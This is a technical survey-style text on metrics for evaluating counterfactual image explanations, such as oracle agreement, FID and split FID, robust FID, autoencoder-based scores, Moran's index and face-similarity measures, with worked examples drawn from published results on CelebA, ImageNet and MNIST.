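If the regressor r predicts 0.80 for an edited portrait on a scale from 0 to 1 and the oracle o predicts 0.55, the portrait contributes 0.25 to the average. Ha and Bender obtained 0.260 for AC-RE, an adaptation of ACE that works on pixels, and 0.184 for Diff-AE-RE, which edits a latent vector. If 1 stands for 100 years, r and o differed by 26 and 18 years on average. Some of this difference would occur without any edit, since two regressors rarely agree exactly. Unchanged images also score well on this measure, as they do on the oracle score over all edits, so it is informative only for edits that brought r close to the intended age.

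Ha and Bender built the classifier r from an existing face classifier by replacing its last layer and freezing the rest. They used the same architecture for the oracle but trained all of its layers, because they expected that adversarial weaknesses might transfer if the two networks shared frozen layers. Hvilshøj and colleagues concede more generally that an attack on the classifier f may also fool the oracle o and so receive an undeservedly good score.

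Transfer probably matters more when there are few classes. With two classes, any disturbance that changes the oracle's label produces the target label, whereas on ImageNet it has to produce one particular class out of a thousand. This may partly explain why GB's tiny changes had an oracle score of 82.8% on the faces while AlexNet's edits without cone projection had an OTA of at most 0.10, although the editing methods and classifiers also differed.

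Adversarial and meaningful changes also overlap more than the premise allows. Jeanneret and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial noise contains meaningful changes and is related to counterfactual perturbations. If two networks respond to a faint texture that nobody notices, a change to that texture transfers between them but is still useless to the engineer who has to interpret it.

### When the classifier relies on a shortcut

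Even if nothing adversarial ever transfers, an oracle can still rank explanations wrongly if f uses a shortcut. Bender and colleagues created such a case by adding a mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits, so that it correlated with smiling. In the extreme case, f ignores the mouth and labels a portrait "smiling" whenever the tag is present. The table shows three edits that make f label the serious man "smiling", and the expected results from two kinds of oracle.

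| Edit | Oracle trained on portraits without tags | Oracle that shares the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the tag | Not smiling | Smiling |
| Adds the tag and raises the mouth | Smiling | Smiling |
| Adds invisible noise that affects only f | Not smiling | Not smiling |

Adding only the tag is the best explanation, because it changes exactly what f relies on. The oracle trained without tags rejects this edit, as it does the noise. It accepts the edit that also raises the mouth, which would lead an engineer to believe that f responds to smiles. A method that makes faithful edits would score lower than one that adds a needless change. Bender and colleagues argue that a counterfactual must expose such a flaw in the classifier, and that doing so matters more than how good the image looks.

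The oracle usually learns from the same data as f, so it may pick up the same shortcut. Väth and colleagues did not train classifiers specifically to serve as oracles. All the trained members of their committee had learned from ImageNet, and several may use an animal's surroundings to identify it. Ha and Bender's age regressor had a shortcut of this kind. Diff-AE-RE often added glasses to make people look older, and when Ha and Bender added glasses to portraits with a separate image editor, the estimated age rose by seven years on average. An oracle trained on similar photographs could easily respond to glasses too, and would then confirm these edits. This may have contributed to Diff-AE-RE's lower Oracle MAE, though the method's changes to face shape and skin may have contributed as well.

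Training on the same data does not guarantee a shared shortcut, however. One network may rely mostly on the tag and another mostly on the mouth, since both predict the label. A distilled copy is a more dependable choice, because it learns from f's outputs and should take over f's response to the tag. Bender and colleagues found large differences between methods with such a copy. These are their results for a ResNet-18 trained on the tagged portraits; FastDiME is a variant of DiME, and SCE is their own method:

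| | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 34.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% | 94.0% |
| Non-adversarial rate | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |

DiME's non-adversarial rate fell from 91.0% on the ordinary smile task, without the tag, to 12.4% here. SCE's 100% shows that a judge of this kind can confirm edits made to explain a classifier with a shortcut, but not that each edit changed the tag, which is a separate measurement. SCE may also have an advantage because it searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy that Bender and colleagues distilled from f, and the judge is another copy of f. SCE's lead over ACE was much smaller when the explained classifier was a vision transformer, at 63.9% against 54.6%.

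A distilled copy has the opposite weakness to an independent oracle. The more exactly it reproduces f, the more of f's local irregularities it may also reproduce. A perfect copy would confirm every flip, including the adversarial ones, so the check works only if the copy has learned f's general behaviour without those irregularities.

An oracle without the shortcut tests whether the edited image now shows the target class, which matters to someone who wants to see what this man would look like with a smile. An engineer looking for faults in f cares more about whether the flip also occurs in a model with different weights, which an oracle that shares the shortcut can test. She can also use both oracles. If the distilled copy's prediction flips but the independent oracle's does not, a shortcut is a plausible cause. If neither flips, she should suspect noise.

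## FID and sFID as measures of realism

An oracle's agreement with the intended class is weak evidence that an edited image is realistic, because the oracle may label a portrait "smiling" even if the editing program has smeared the cheek. Researchers therefore measure realism separately, usually with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a metric adopted from work on image generators. FID compares a set of real images with a set of edited ones, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike.

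### The calculation

The first step is to run every image through an Inception network, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep the output of a late layer as the image's feature vector. The usual layer has 2,048 features. The next step is to compute a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ for each set. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. These go into the formula

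FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in the edited ones. The means contribute 0.5² = 0.25 and the standard deviations another 0.25, so FID is 0.5.

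With several features, FID also depends on the correlations between them. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.8 in the edited ones. FID would be 0 for either feature alone, but it is 0.42 for the two together. This could happen if an editing program added grey hair every time it added wrinkles.

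FID depends only on the means and covariances of the features. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has the same mean and standard deviation as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The FID between the two is therefore 0, even though they have hardly any values in common.

### Why an unedited copy scores 0

If a program returns its inputs unchanged, the input and output sets have the same feature means and covariances, so the FID between them is exactly 0, the lowest possible score. An edit to a small region also preserves most of the photograph and its features. Jeanneret and colleagues consider FID strongly biased because the untouched pixels dominate the result.

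*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports both FID and pixel distance for three pairs of ImageNet classes. It compares its method, ECED, which edits only a region that a saliency map has marked as important, with DVCE, the diffusion method that introduced cone projection and redraws the whole image. Each cell gives the ℓ1 pixel distance, then FID.

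| Classes | ECED, explaining VGG-16 | ECED, explaining ResNet50 | DVCE, explaining a Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 6,733; 33.0 | 16,292; 63.1 | 28,373; 124.9 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 7,761; 23.3 | 8,917; 47.0 | 28,757; 122.3 |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 6,765; 27.4 | 7,776; 44.3 | 19,857; 163.2 |

In every row, FID rises with the amount of change. DVCE's images may also look less real, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes to its FID. But a researcher who reports FID as realism and pixel distance as minimality may be measuring largely the same thing with both.

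FID does not measure closeness to the individual input either. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that it does not account for which edit belongs to which input, so a good generator could get a low FID with realistic images unrelated to the inputs. Shuffling the edited images among the inputs would leave FID unchanged.

Perfect edits can also have a poor FID. Suppose that 80% of the portraits in a test set show young people, and a program perfectly edits every portrait to flip its age label. Then 80% of the edited portraits show old people. For a feature that is 0 for young faces and 1 for old ones, the mean rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays at 0.4, so this feature alone adds 0.36 to FID, whereas an unedited copy of the test set has an FID of 0.

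### Splitting the dataset

Jeanneret and colleagues introduced split FID (sFID) to remove the advantage of copied pixels. They divide the dataset into two parts, edit the images in one and compute FID between these edits and the real images in the other, so no edit is compared with a set that contains its original. They repeat this ten times and report the mean.

The next table compares DiME with ACE on five tasks. BDD-OIA, an extension of the driving dataset BDD100k, was used to train the classifier being explained. The last row uses the ℓ2 variant of ACE, and the other rows use the ℓ1 variant.

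| FID → sFID | DiME | ACE | DiME minus ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA | 13.70 → 26.06 | 2.09 → 22.13 | 11.61 → 3.93 |
| BDD100k | 7.94 → 11.40 | 1.02 → 6.25 | 6.92 → 5.15 |
| CelebA, smile | 3.17 → 4.89 | 1.27 → 3.97 | 1.90 → 0.92 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 18.1 → 27.7 | 3.21 → 20.2 | 14.9 → 7.5 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 18.7 → 27.8 | 16.4 → 28.2 | 2.3 → −0.4 |

On BDD-OIA, DiME's FID is more than six times ACE's, but its sFID is only 18% higher. ACE restores the original pixels outside the region it edits, whereas DiME passes the whole image through its diffusion model, so we should expect FID to favour ACE. If the split used in sFID added the same amount to both methods' scores, the FID gap of 11.61 would remain. The gap shrinks in every row, which supports the view that copied pixels lower ACE's FID, although the larger sampling error in sFID may also hide some real differences in quality.

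On CelebA-HQ "age", the order reverses, and DiME is ahead by 0.4. This is a small margin, and the tables give the mean of the ten splits without their spread. Luu and colleagues caution that sFID depends on how the subsets are divided. Their own result on the same task is more striking:

| CelebA-HQ, age | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|
| ECED | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| ACE ℓ2 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |

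FID and sFID rank ACE, DiME and ECED in opposite orders. However, Luu and colleagues took the figures for ACE and DiME from the ACE paper, while ECED explained a different classifier at a higher resolution.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested the bias within ACE. ACE's intermediate images stay close to the inputs but can contain artefacts. Passing them through the diffusion model once more removes the artefacts but also alters hair and background. For "age", the intermediate images have the better FID (3.93 against 4.23) and the cleaned ones have the better sFID (6.20 against 6.71). For "smile", the intermediate images again have the better FID (1.87 against 2.64), but the sFID values are nearly equal (4.63 and 4.61). They regard the experiment as confirmation of the bias, though the "age" result supports this conclusion better than the "smile" result.

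In work on image generators, sFID usually stands for *spatial* FID, a different metric that applies the FID formula to an intermediate Inception layer whose features still record where in the image something appears. Spatial FID does not split the dataset and was not designed to deal with copied pixels. An sFID of 5 in a paper on image generators is therefore not comparable with DiME's 4.89 on CelebA.

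### What splitting leaves unsolved

Leaving most of a photograph unchanged still improves sFID, because the copied pixels are already realistic. A program that returns its inputs unchanged would score the FID between two halves of the real dataset, and an editing method will rarely score lower. Reporting that score as a baseline would show how much of ACE's 22.13 on BDD-OIA comes from the split alone, but the ACE tables do not include it.

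The baseline is above 0 because two samples from the same source never have identical means and covariances. For d independent features with variance 1 and two samples of n images each, the expected FID is roughly

2d/n + d(d + 1)/(2n)

as long as n is much larger than d. The first term comes from the means and the second from the covariances. With 64 features, two sets of 10,000 images score about 0.22 and two sets of 1,000 images about 2.2, although the true distance is 0 in both cases. Since sFID uses only half the images for each set, it roughly doubles this error. With all 2,048 Inception features the covariance term is far larger, and a set of 1,000 images is too small even to determine the matrix.

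FID and sFID scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. For "smile", ACE ℓ1 has an sFID of 3.97 on CelebA and 20.2 on CelebA-HQ. Test sets from CelebA-HQ are usually much smaller, so much of the difference may come from sample size. The same problem can arise within one table when each method is scored only on its successful edits.

Researchers on image generators have proposed replacements that avoid this bias. The kernel Inception distance keeps the Inception features but compares the two sets by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

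MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are feature vectors of two real images, b and b′ are those of two edited ones, and k measures the similarity of a pair. The result is 0 when, on average, edited images are as similar to real ones as images within each set are to each other. MMD needs no covariance matrix and has an estimator whose expected value does not depend on sample size. CMMD also uses MMD, but takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Both replacements still reward copying, since unedited copies would score about 0 against their inputs.

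FID and sFID also cannot measure the realism of a single image, because one image has no covariance. They do not reliably reveal a few bad images in a large set either. Suppose that 99 of 100 edits have a feature distributed like that of the real images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but an obvious artefact puts the last edit at 5. The mean becomes 0.05 and the standard deviation 1.11, so FID is about 0.015. Shifting all 100 edits by 0.12 would give the same value, so the score cannot distinguish one ruined image from a slight change to all of them.

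### The choice of reference set

FID measures distance to a reference set, and researchers choose different reference sets. Väth and colleagues want counterfactuals to be realistic examples of the target class, but they compute FID between the source images and the edited images. When a cheetah becomes a leopard, the features have to move away from those of cheetahs, so the intended change raises FID along with any artefacts.

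*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) uses training images of the target class for comparison instead. An unedited cheetah image no longer scores 0, but any real photograph of a leopard is ideal, whether or not it resembles the input.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reports two FID distances. FID_t measures realism by comparing the edited images with real images of the target class, and FID_s measures proximity by comparing them with images of the source class. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten object classes.

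The two distances constrain each other because the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality. Measured this way, the distance between the source and target classes cannot exceed the sum of the distances from the edits to each class. If real images of the two classes have an FID of 100 from each other and the edits have an FID_t of 4, the square roots are 10 and 2, so the square root of FID_s must be at least 8, and FID_s at least 64. A low FID_s on its own may mean that the edits never reached the target class.

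On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow scored 62.54 for FID_t and 117.03 for FID_s, against 115.04 and 153.41 for C3LT, an older method. Both flipped at least 99% of the images. Sevellec and colleagues take an improvement in both distances as a sign that the edits are nearly minimal. This is reasonable for the sets as a whole, but FID_s would stay the same if the edited images were swapped among inputs of the same class. FastDiME flipped only 16% of the images and still had the highest FID_s, 175.64, so a large distance from the source class can evidently result from damaged images as well as from a successful change of class.

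Sevellec and colleagues note that their values are higher than usual because each reference set contains test images of only one class. Each CIFAR-10 set has 1,000 images, which is fewer than the usual number of Inception features. They recommend comparing methods within their protocol and ignoring the absolute numbers.

| Reference set | Example | Scores well by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | FID in Väth and colleagues | An unedited copy |
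| Real images that were not edited | sFID in Jeanneret and colleagues | An unedited copy |
| Real images of the target class | FID in Zaher and colleagues, FID_t in Sevellec and colleagues | Any real photograph of the target class |
| Real images of the source class | FID_s in Sevellec and colleagues | An unedited copy, or any real photograph of the source class |

### The feature network and the layer

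Inception learned to classify everyday objects in photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet has no class for smiling or young people, so on a portrait the network may respond more strongly to a tie or a microphone than to a badly drawn mouth. Sevellec and colleagues consider networks trained on ImageNet unsuitable for handwritten digits, so they take the features from the classifier they are explaining. This puts the scores on a very different scale. CounterFlow's FID_s is 117 on CIFAR-10 with Inception features, but 3,225 on MNIST with the classifier's features.

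FID also depends on which Inception layer supplies the features. Väth and colleagues use a setting with 64 features, which in their software come from an early layer. This layer responds mainly to colours, edges and simple textures, so FID may miss an error such as an animal with five legs. They also compute FID separately for each combination of source and target class, with 50 images in each group. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 independent directions, so the covariance matrix has no variance in at least 15 of its 64 directions.

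Taking features from the explained classifier creates a further problem. An adversarial edit changes the classifier's output and usually the features just before it. If the reference images come from the target class, the edit may then look realistic because it fooled the classifier, which makes FID partly a second measure of validity.

Hvilshøj and colleagues also replaced Inception, because their images were much smaller than the 299 × 299 pixels it was designed for. They used 256 features from the last hidden layer of a network identical to the one that GB and GL explained, and compared the edits with the test set. Of the three methods, GB makes the smallest changes, and GEN makes the largest and most realistic ones.

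| FID with 256 features | GB | GL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.2 | 308.4 | 90.7 |
| MNIST, rescaled pixels and retrained networks | 24.9 | 173.8 | 37.9 |
| CelebA-HQ, makeup | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |

On MNIST, GB scored better than GEN, although GEN's digits look much more like the target class to a person. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the network may filter out tiny changes like GB's, or that such changes hardly affect the means and covariances. They write that GL also scored better than GEN, but their table contradicts this. Rescaling the pixels and retraining the network roughly halved all three scores, although the edited digits were the same.

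On the face images, FID ranked GEN first, as a person would. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that FID is less vulnerable to adversarial changes on complex data, and they expect their results to carry over to Inception. That is uncertain, because GB and GL computed their changes against a network with the same architecture as the one that supplied the features. If the weights were also the same, those features would be unusually sensitive to the changes, and Inception's features might barely change.

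### FID with robust features

Zaher and colleagues report a variant called R-FID, which keeps the FID formula but replaces the feature network with one trained to resist adversarial attacks. Suppose a program adds faint noise to a photograph of a cat until a classifier labels it "dog". An ordinary feature network may also respond to the noise and produce features closer to those of real dogs. A robust network is largely unaffected by the noise, so the image's features remain those of a cat, far from those of real dogs.

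PCG's developers tested it and four other methods on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. All five search the latent space of the same kind of generator.

| Method | FID | R-FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 95% |

REVISE, which penalises pixel distance, has a better FID than VSGD but a worse R-FID. This is consistent with Zaher and colleagues' description of the REVISE edits they display as adversarial. RSGD and RSGD-C have almost equal FIDs, but their R-FIDs differ by almost ten points.

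The two networks may have different scales, so only the comparison between methods is informative, not the rise from 18.5 to 50.1 itself. That comparison may favour PCG. PCG measures its path through the latent space with the features of another robust network, so the method and the score both use robust features to measure similarity. PCG also starts its search from a real image of the target class, and the reference set consists of images of that class.

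R-FID depends on this reference. If it were computed against the inputs instead, the effect would reverse, because an adversarial edit would barely change the robust features and would therefore score close to 0.

### IM1 and IM2

The developers of GL introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2, that can be computed for a single image. They require an autoencoder for each class, trained to compress and rebuild only images of that class. An autoencoder that has seen only nines should rebuild a nine well and a seven badly. For an edit x′ from class y to class y′,

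IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_y′(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_y(x′)‖² + ε)

where AE_y′ and AE_y are the autoencoders for the target and source class, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a program turns a seven into a nine. If the autoencoder for nines rebuilds the result with an error of 2 and the one for sevens with an error of 8, IM1 is 0.25. For the unedited seven the errors might be reversed, which gives 4. Lower is better, so in principle IM1 penalises an unedited copy, as FID against the inputs does not.

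In practice, the autoencoders are less selective. On MNIST, Hvilshøj and colleagues measured 0.99 for GB and GL and 0.88 for GEN. Values close to 1 mean that both autoencoders rebuild the edits about equally well. On the faces, the scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, and GEN, the most realistic method, scored worst. Apparently, an autoencoder trained on faces without makeup can also rebuild a face with makeup.

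IM1 is also unreliable for individual images. In one example, an image of a 1 was edited into a 7 and into a 0. Both results looked equally realistic, but the 7's score was twice as good. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that the 0 has a larger error only because it has more white pixels.

IM2 compares the reconstruction by the target class's autoencoder with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes:

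IM2 = ‖AE_y′(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

A low IM2 indicates that the edit fits both the target class and the dataset as a whole. But the two autoencoders that IM2 compares also produce similar reconstructions when an image is nearly empty. Hvilshøj and colleagues found an almost black image with a lower (better) IM2 than a legible eight.

The denominator of IM2 is the sum of the absolute pixel values, so it depends on the pixel scale. Consider a digit of 784 pixels, of which 100 are white and the rest black. On a scale from 0 to 1, the denominator is 100. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, every pixel has an absolute value of 0.5, so the denominator is 392 and the same reconstructions give an IM2 about a quarter as large. In the rescaling experiment, GL scored 0.0053 on the scale from −0.5 to 0.5, and GEN scored 0.0147 on the scale from 0 to 1. A reader who found these two scores in separate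 papers would prefer GL, although GEN was better on both scales. Hvilshøj and colleagues believe that this partly explains a tenfold difference between published IM2 scores.

### Moran's index

Kareem and colleagues propose a test that needs no trained network at all. Moran's index, a statistic from geography, measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. They apply it to the pixels of an edited image:

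I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the value of pixel i and x̄ is the mean. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all weights. An image with large uniform areas scores close to 1, and random noise scores close to 0. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels also scores about 0, because each pixel has four neighbours of its own colour and four of the other, and their contributions cancel.

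In one example, several methods edited a seven to look like a three. The original scored 0.723 and three of the edits between 0.685 and 0.728. The fourth, by Alibi-Proto-CF, had a checkerboard pattern in one corner and scored 0.451. Alibi-Proto-CF is the method that Hvilshøj and colleagues call GL. The averages on MNIST show the same contrast:

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) | Moran's index (higher is better) |
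|---|---|---|
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Alibi-CF | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.70 |

The method with the best IM1 has the worst Moran's index, and the same is true on CIFAR-10. Alibi-Proto-CF minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error as part of its search, which probably helps it on a metric based on autoencoders.

Kareem and colleagues computed a third plausibility score, the average structural similarity between an edit and real images of the target class. Across 22,877 edited digits, its rank correlation was 0.014 with IM1 and 0.262 with Moran's index. On CIFAR-10 the correlations were −0.066 and 0.17. They conclude that the scores capture different aspects of plausibility and that human judgement may be indispensable.

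Moran's index can detect coarse noise in a single image, which FID cannot. Shifting pixels by one grey level barely changes the index, so it does not detect an adversarial portrait. Alibi-CF, which makes by far the smallest changes to the digits, scores 0.68, and Kareem and colleagues attribute this to edits that stay close to the original without being more plausible. Blurring an image raises the index, and real texture, such as fur or grass, lowers it. Kareem and colleagues also tried the difference between the edit's index and the original's, which would allow for texture, but it separated the methods less clearly, and an unedited copy again gets a perfect score.

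## Face verification and feature similarity

A minimal edit to a face image should preserve the person's identity. Adding a smile to a man's portrait, for example, should produce a portrait of the same man. Face verification accuracy (FVA) is the share of edits that a face verification network classifies as showing the same person as the input.

### How the network compares two faces

Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) describe *VGGFace2*, the training data that most of these networks use. It contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, mostly celebrities. They train a ResNet-50 to classify each photograph as one of the 8,631 people in the training set. The feature vector is the 2,048-entry output of the layer before the classification layer. The network has to recognise each person in hundreds of different photographs, so it learns to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same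 person. This largely carries over to people outside the training data.

To collect varied pictures, Cao and colleagues searched for each name on its own, then again with "sideview" and "very young" added. A network trained on these pictures learns to discount pose and lighting and, to some extent, age.

If v(x) is the feature vector of image x, FVA over N edits is

FVA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[cos(v(xᵢ), v(x′ᵢ)) > 0.5]

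Jeanneret and colleagues credit FVA to *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020). In that paper, Singla, Pollack and colleagues trained a generator to turn a portrait into a series of versions to which f gives a steadily higher target probability. On CelebA, their FVA ranged from 72.2% for "young" to 87.3% for "bangs". They also reported latent space closeness (LSC), the share of inputs that are closer to their own edit than to any other edit in the generator's feature space. LSC needs no threshold, but the later comparisons of DiVE, STEEX, DiME and ACE kept FVA and dropped LSC.

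Singla and colleagues also varied the weight of the loss term that makes f's output match the requested probability. These are the results for "young":

| Weight of the classifier term | FVA | LSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 77.2 |
| 1 (the setting they used) | 72.2 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| 100 | 42.2 | 55.4 |

At weight 0, FVA is nearly perfect, but the training no longer directly penalises edits that fail to produce the requested output. The other rows show no steady trade-off. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 improves FVA by almost 25 points but worsens LSC by 10, so which edits count as closer to their inputs depends on the score used. Differences between training runs may explain part of this. Later papers quote an FVA of 72.2% as this method's result for "young", but a weight of 10 would have given 96.8%, with a worse FID (62.4 instead of 53.4).

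### From a threshold to an average

Suppose one edited portrait has a similarity of 0.52 to its input and another has 0.98. Both count as the same person, so FVA is 100%, even though the first was nearly classed as a different person. An edit at 0.48 would count as a different person, although it is almost as similar to its input as the one at 0.52.

The network's normal task is to match photographs taken on different occasions. An edited copy shares its pose, lighting and background with the input, so it usually passes the threshold easily. Once most edits pass, FVA can hardly distinguish between methods. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed face similarity (FS), which uses the same network but averages the cosine similarities directly:

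FS = (1/N) · Σᵢ cos(v(xᵢ), v(x′ᵢ))

The table gives FVA, then FS, for DiME and the two variants of ACE.

| Task | DiME | ACE ℓ1 | ACE ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 98.3; 0.729 | 99.9; 0.874 | 99.9; 0.867 |
| CelebA, age | 95.3; 0.671 | 99.6; 0.782 | 99.6; 0.797 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 96.7; 0.673 | 100.0; 0.894 | 100.0; 0.844 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 95.0; 0.660 | 99.6; 0.809 | 99.6; 0.774 |

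The two variants of ACE have identical FVA on every task, but their FS differs by up to 0.05. FVA still detects gross failures, such as DiVE's score of 35.7% on CelebA-HQ "smile". That score is probably low in large part because DiVE's generative model reconstructs these portraits poorly.

FS has a weakness too, because an average can hide a few badly altered faces. Suppose method A produces two edits with similarities of 0.52 and 0.52, and method B produces two with 0.98 and 0.48. A has the better FVA (100% against 50%), but B has the better FS (0.73 against 0.52). Researchers who report both scores, or the full distribution of similarities, don't have to choose between these rankings.

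### SimSiam similarity for other images

A street scene has no identity to verify, so for such images Jeanneret and colleagues keep the formula for FS but take the features from SimSiam. They call the result SimSiam similarity (S3). Chen and He introduced this network in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020). Training makes two altered views of one image, for example by cropping and recolouring it differently, passes both through the same encoder, and adjusts the weights to increase the cosine similarity between the two outputs.

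An encoder that gave the same output for every image would achieve perfect similarity without learning anything. As *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains, SimSiam prevents this collapse with a stop-gradient. It treats the output for one view of an image as fixed while moving the other view's output towards it, then swaps their roles.

SimSiam is trained with cosine similarity, so S3 compares images the way the network learned to compare them. But the network also learned to give less weight to the kinds of alteration that distinguish the two views of a training image. If these include colour shifts, S3 may understate the change when an edit needlessly gives a whole street scene a blue tint.

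### What counts as a high score

Jeanneret and colleagues compared FS and S3 on CelebA-HQ. They included random pairs of portraits as a reference point, and also ACE's intermediate images, which come straight from the adversarial attack. The ACE row uses the ℓ1 variant for "smile" and the ℓ2 variant for "age".

| | FS, smile | S3, smile | FS, age | S3, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.265 | 0.434 | 0.265 | 0.434 |
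| DiME | 0.673 | 0.940 | 0.660 | 0.938 |
| ACE | 0.894 | 0.988 | 0.774 | 0.942 |
| ACE before clean-up | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.830 | 0.987 |

Unrelated portraits score above 0 on both measures. Their S3 is 0.43, probably because every portrait has a large face in the middle. We can rescale a score s to (s − r)/(1 − r), where r is the score of random pairs, so that a random portrait scores 0 and an unedited copy scores 1. For "smile", DiME then scores 0.56 in FS and 0.89 in S3, and ACE scores 0.86 and 0.98. FS, the measure designed for faces, places DiME's edits only a little over halfway from a random portrait to the original, so DiME's S3 of 0.94 before rescaling does not mean that the face is nearly unchanged.

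ACE's images before clean-up have the best scores in all four columns, despite their artefacts, because the clean-up redraws the edited region and moves the face further from the original. A researcher who chose between the two stages by FS or S3 alone would skip the clean-up. A portrait with invisible adversarial noise would probably score even higher, and an unedited copy scores exactly 1.

The two scores rank the four rows in the same order on both tasks, and Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the scores are equivalent in a similar context. The matching order is weak evidence of equivalence, because any usable similarity score would rank random pairs last. Two otherwise unrelated scores would put the remaining three rows in the same order one time in six. The second task adds little evidence because it compares the same methods on the same kind of image.

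The sizes of the gaps also differ. For "age", ACE leads DiME by 0.115 in FS but by only 0.004 in S3, a margin that another sample of portraits might have reversed. ACE's FS score is closer to that of its own intermediate images than to DiME's. Jeanneret and colleagues prefer FS for faces because its network was trained for them.

The comparison also covers only faces, where S3 is not needed. On BDD100k driving scenes, DiME has an S3 of 0.946 and ACE ℓ1 has 0.997, but the tables include no value for random pairs of scenes. DiME's edits would be 73% of the way from a random scene to the original if two unrelated scenes typically scored 0.8, and 91% if they typically scored 0.4. On ImageNet animals, ACE's S3 is between 0.78 and 0.92. These lower values do not necessarily mean that the edits are worse, since turning one animal into another presumably requires a larger change than adding a smile.

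### Changes the face network discounts

A person's expression changes from one photograph to the next, so a network trained to recognise people learns to give expression little weight. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations*, tested how much information about expression remains in such a network's features. They froze a ResNet50 trained on VGGFace2 and trained a classifier on its features to distinguish six expressions, using posed photographs of 230 people. The features contained significant information about expression. When they suppressed this information, verification became only slightly less accurate.

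The network therefore encodes expression, even though expression hardly affects how it compares identities. In a made-up example with one feature for identity and one for expression, a serious portrait has the vector (1, −0.2) and a smiling portrait of the same man has (1, 0.2). A classifier can separate them using the second number, but their cosine similarity is still 0.96/1.04, or 0.92. This also explains how researchers can retrain a face verification network to recognise attributes such as "Smiling" for MNAC.

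FS may barely fall if a program adds a smile and also furrows the brow needlessly. Adding the smile alone should not lower FS much either, so DiME's FS of 0.67 for "smile" on CelebA-HQ probably reflects changes to other parts of the face.

Face verification can also miss changes to hair. *Explainable Face Recognition* used three face recognition networks, one trained on VGGFace2, to test methods that locate the regions behind a match. It altered one region of a face at a time, such as the nose or mouth, to create a face that the network classified as a different person. According to its supplement, none of the networks tested so far used the hair or chin.

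The ACE experiments fit this finding. The diffusion pass that removes artefacts from ACE's intermediate images also alters the hair. Yet FVA stayed at about 99.9% and FS at about 0.87 for every version that Jeanneret and colleagues compared, so they omitted both scores from the results. (The 0.87 presumably refers to "smile", since ACE's FS for "age" on CelebA was about 0.80.) Judged by FS alone, restoring the original hair would have seemed to make no difference to minimality.

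### Age edits and uneven accuracy

A convincing age edit changes more of the face than a smile edit, because it has to alter skin and wrinkles as well as small details. Accordingly, DiME and both variants of ACE have lower FS for "age" than for "smile" on both datasets. FVA is less consistent. On CelebA, DiVE and STEEX have slightly higher FVA for "age" than for "smile", whereas DiVE100 has much lower FVA for "age".

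A lower FS for "age" therefore does not indicate a worse method. The method with the highest FS for "age" may even be the one that ages people least, stopping as soon as f changes its decision. Real photographs of the same people at different ages could help estimate what FS a perfect age edit would have. Cao and colleagues assembled such photographs for 100 people in their test set, grouped by whether the person looked younger than 34. The similarity between the two groups would be only a rough guide, because real photographs also differ in lighting and pose.

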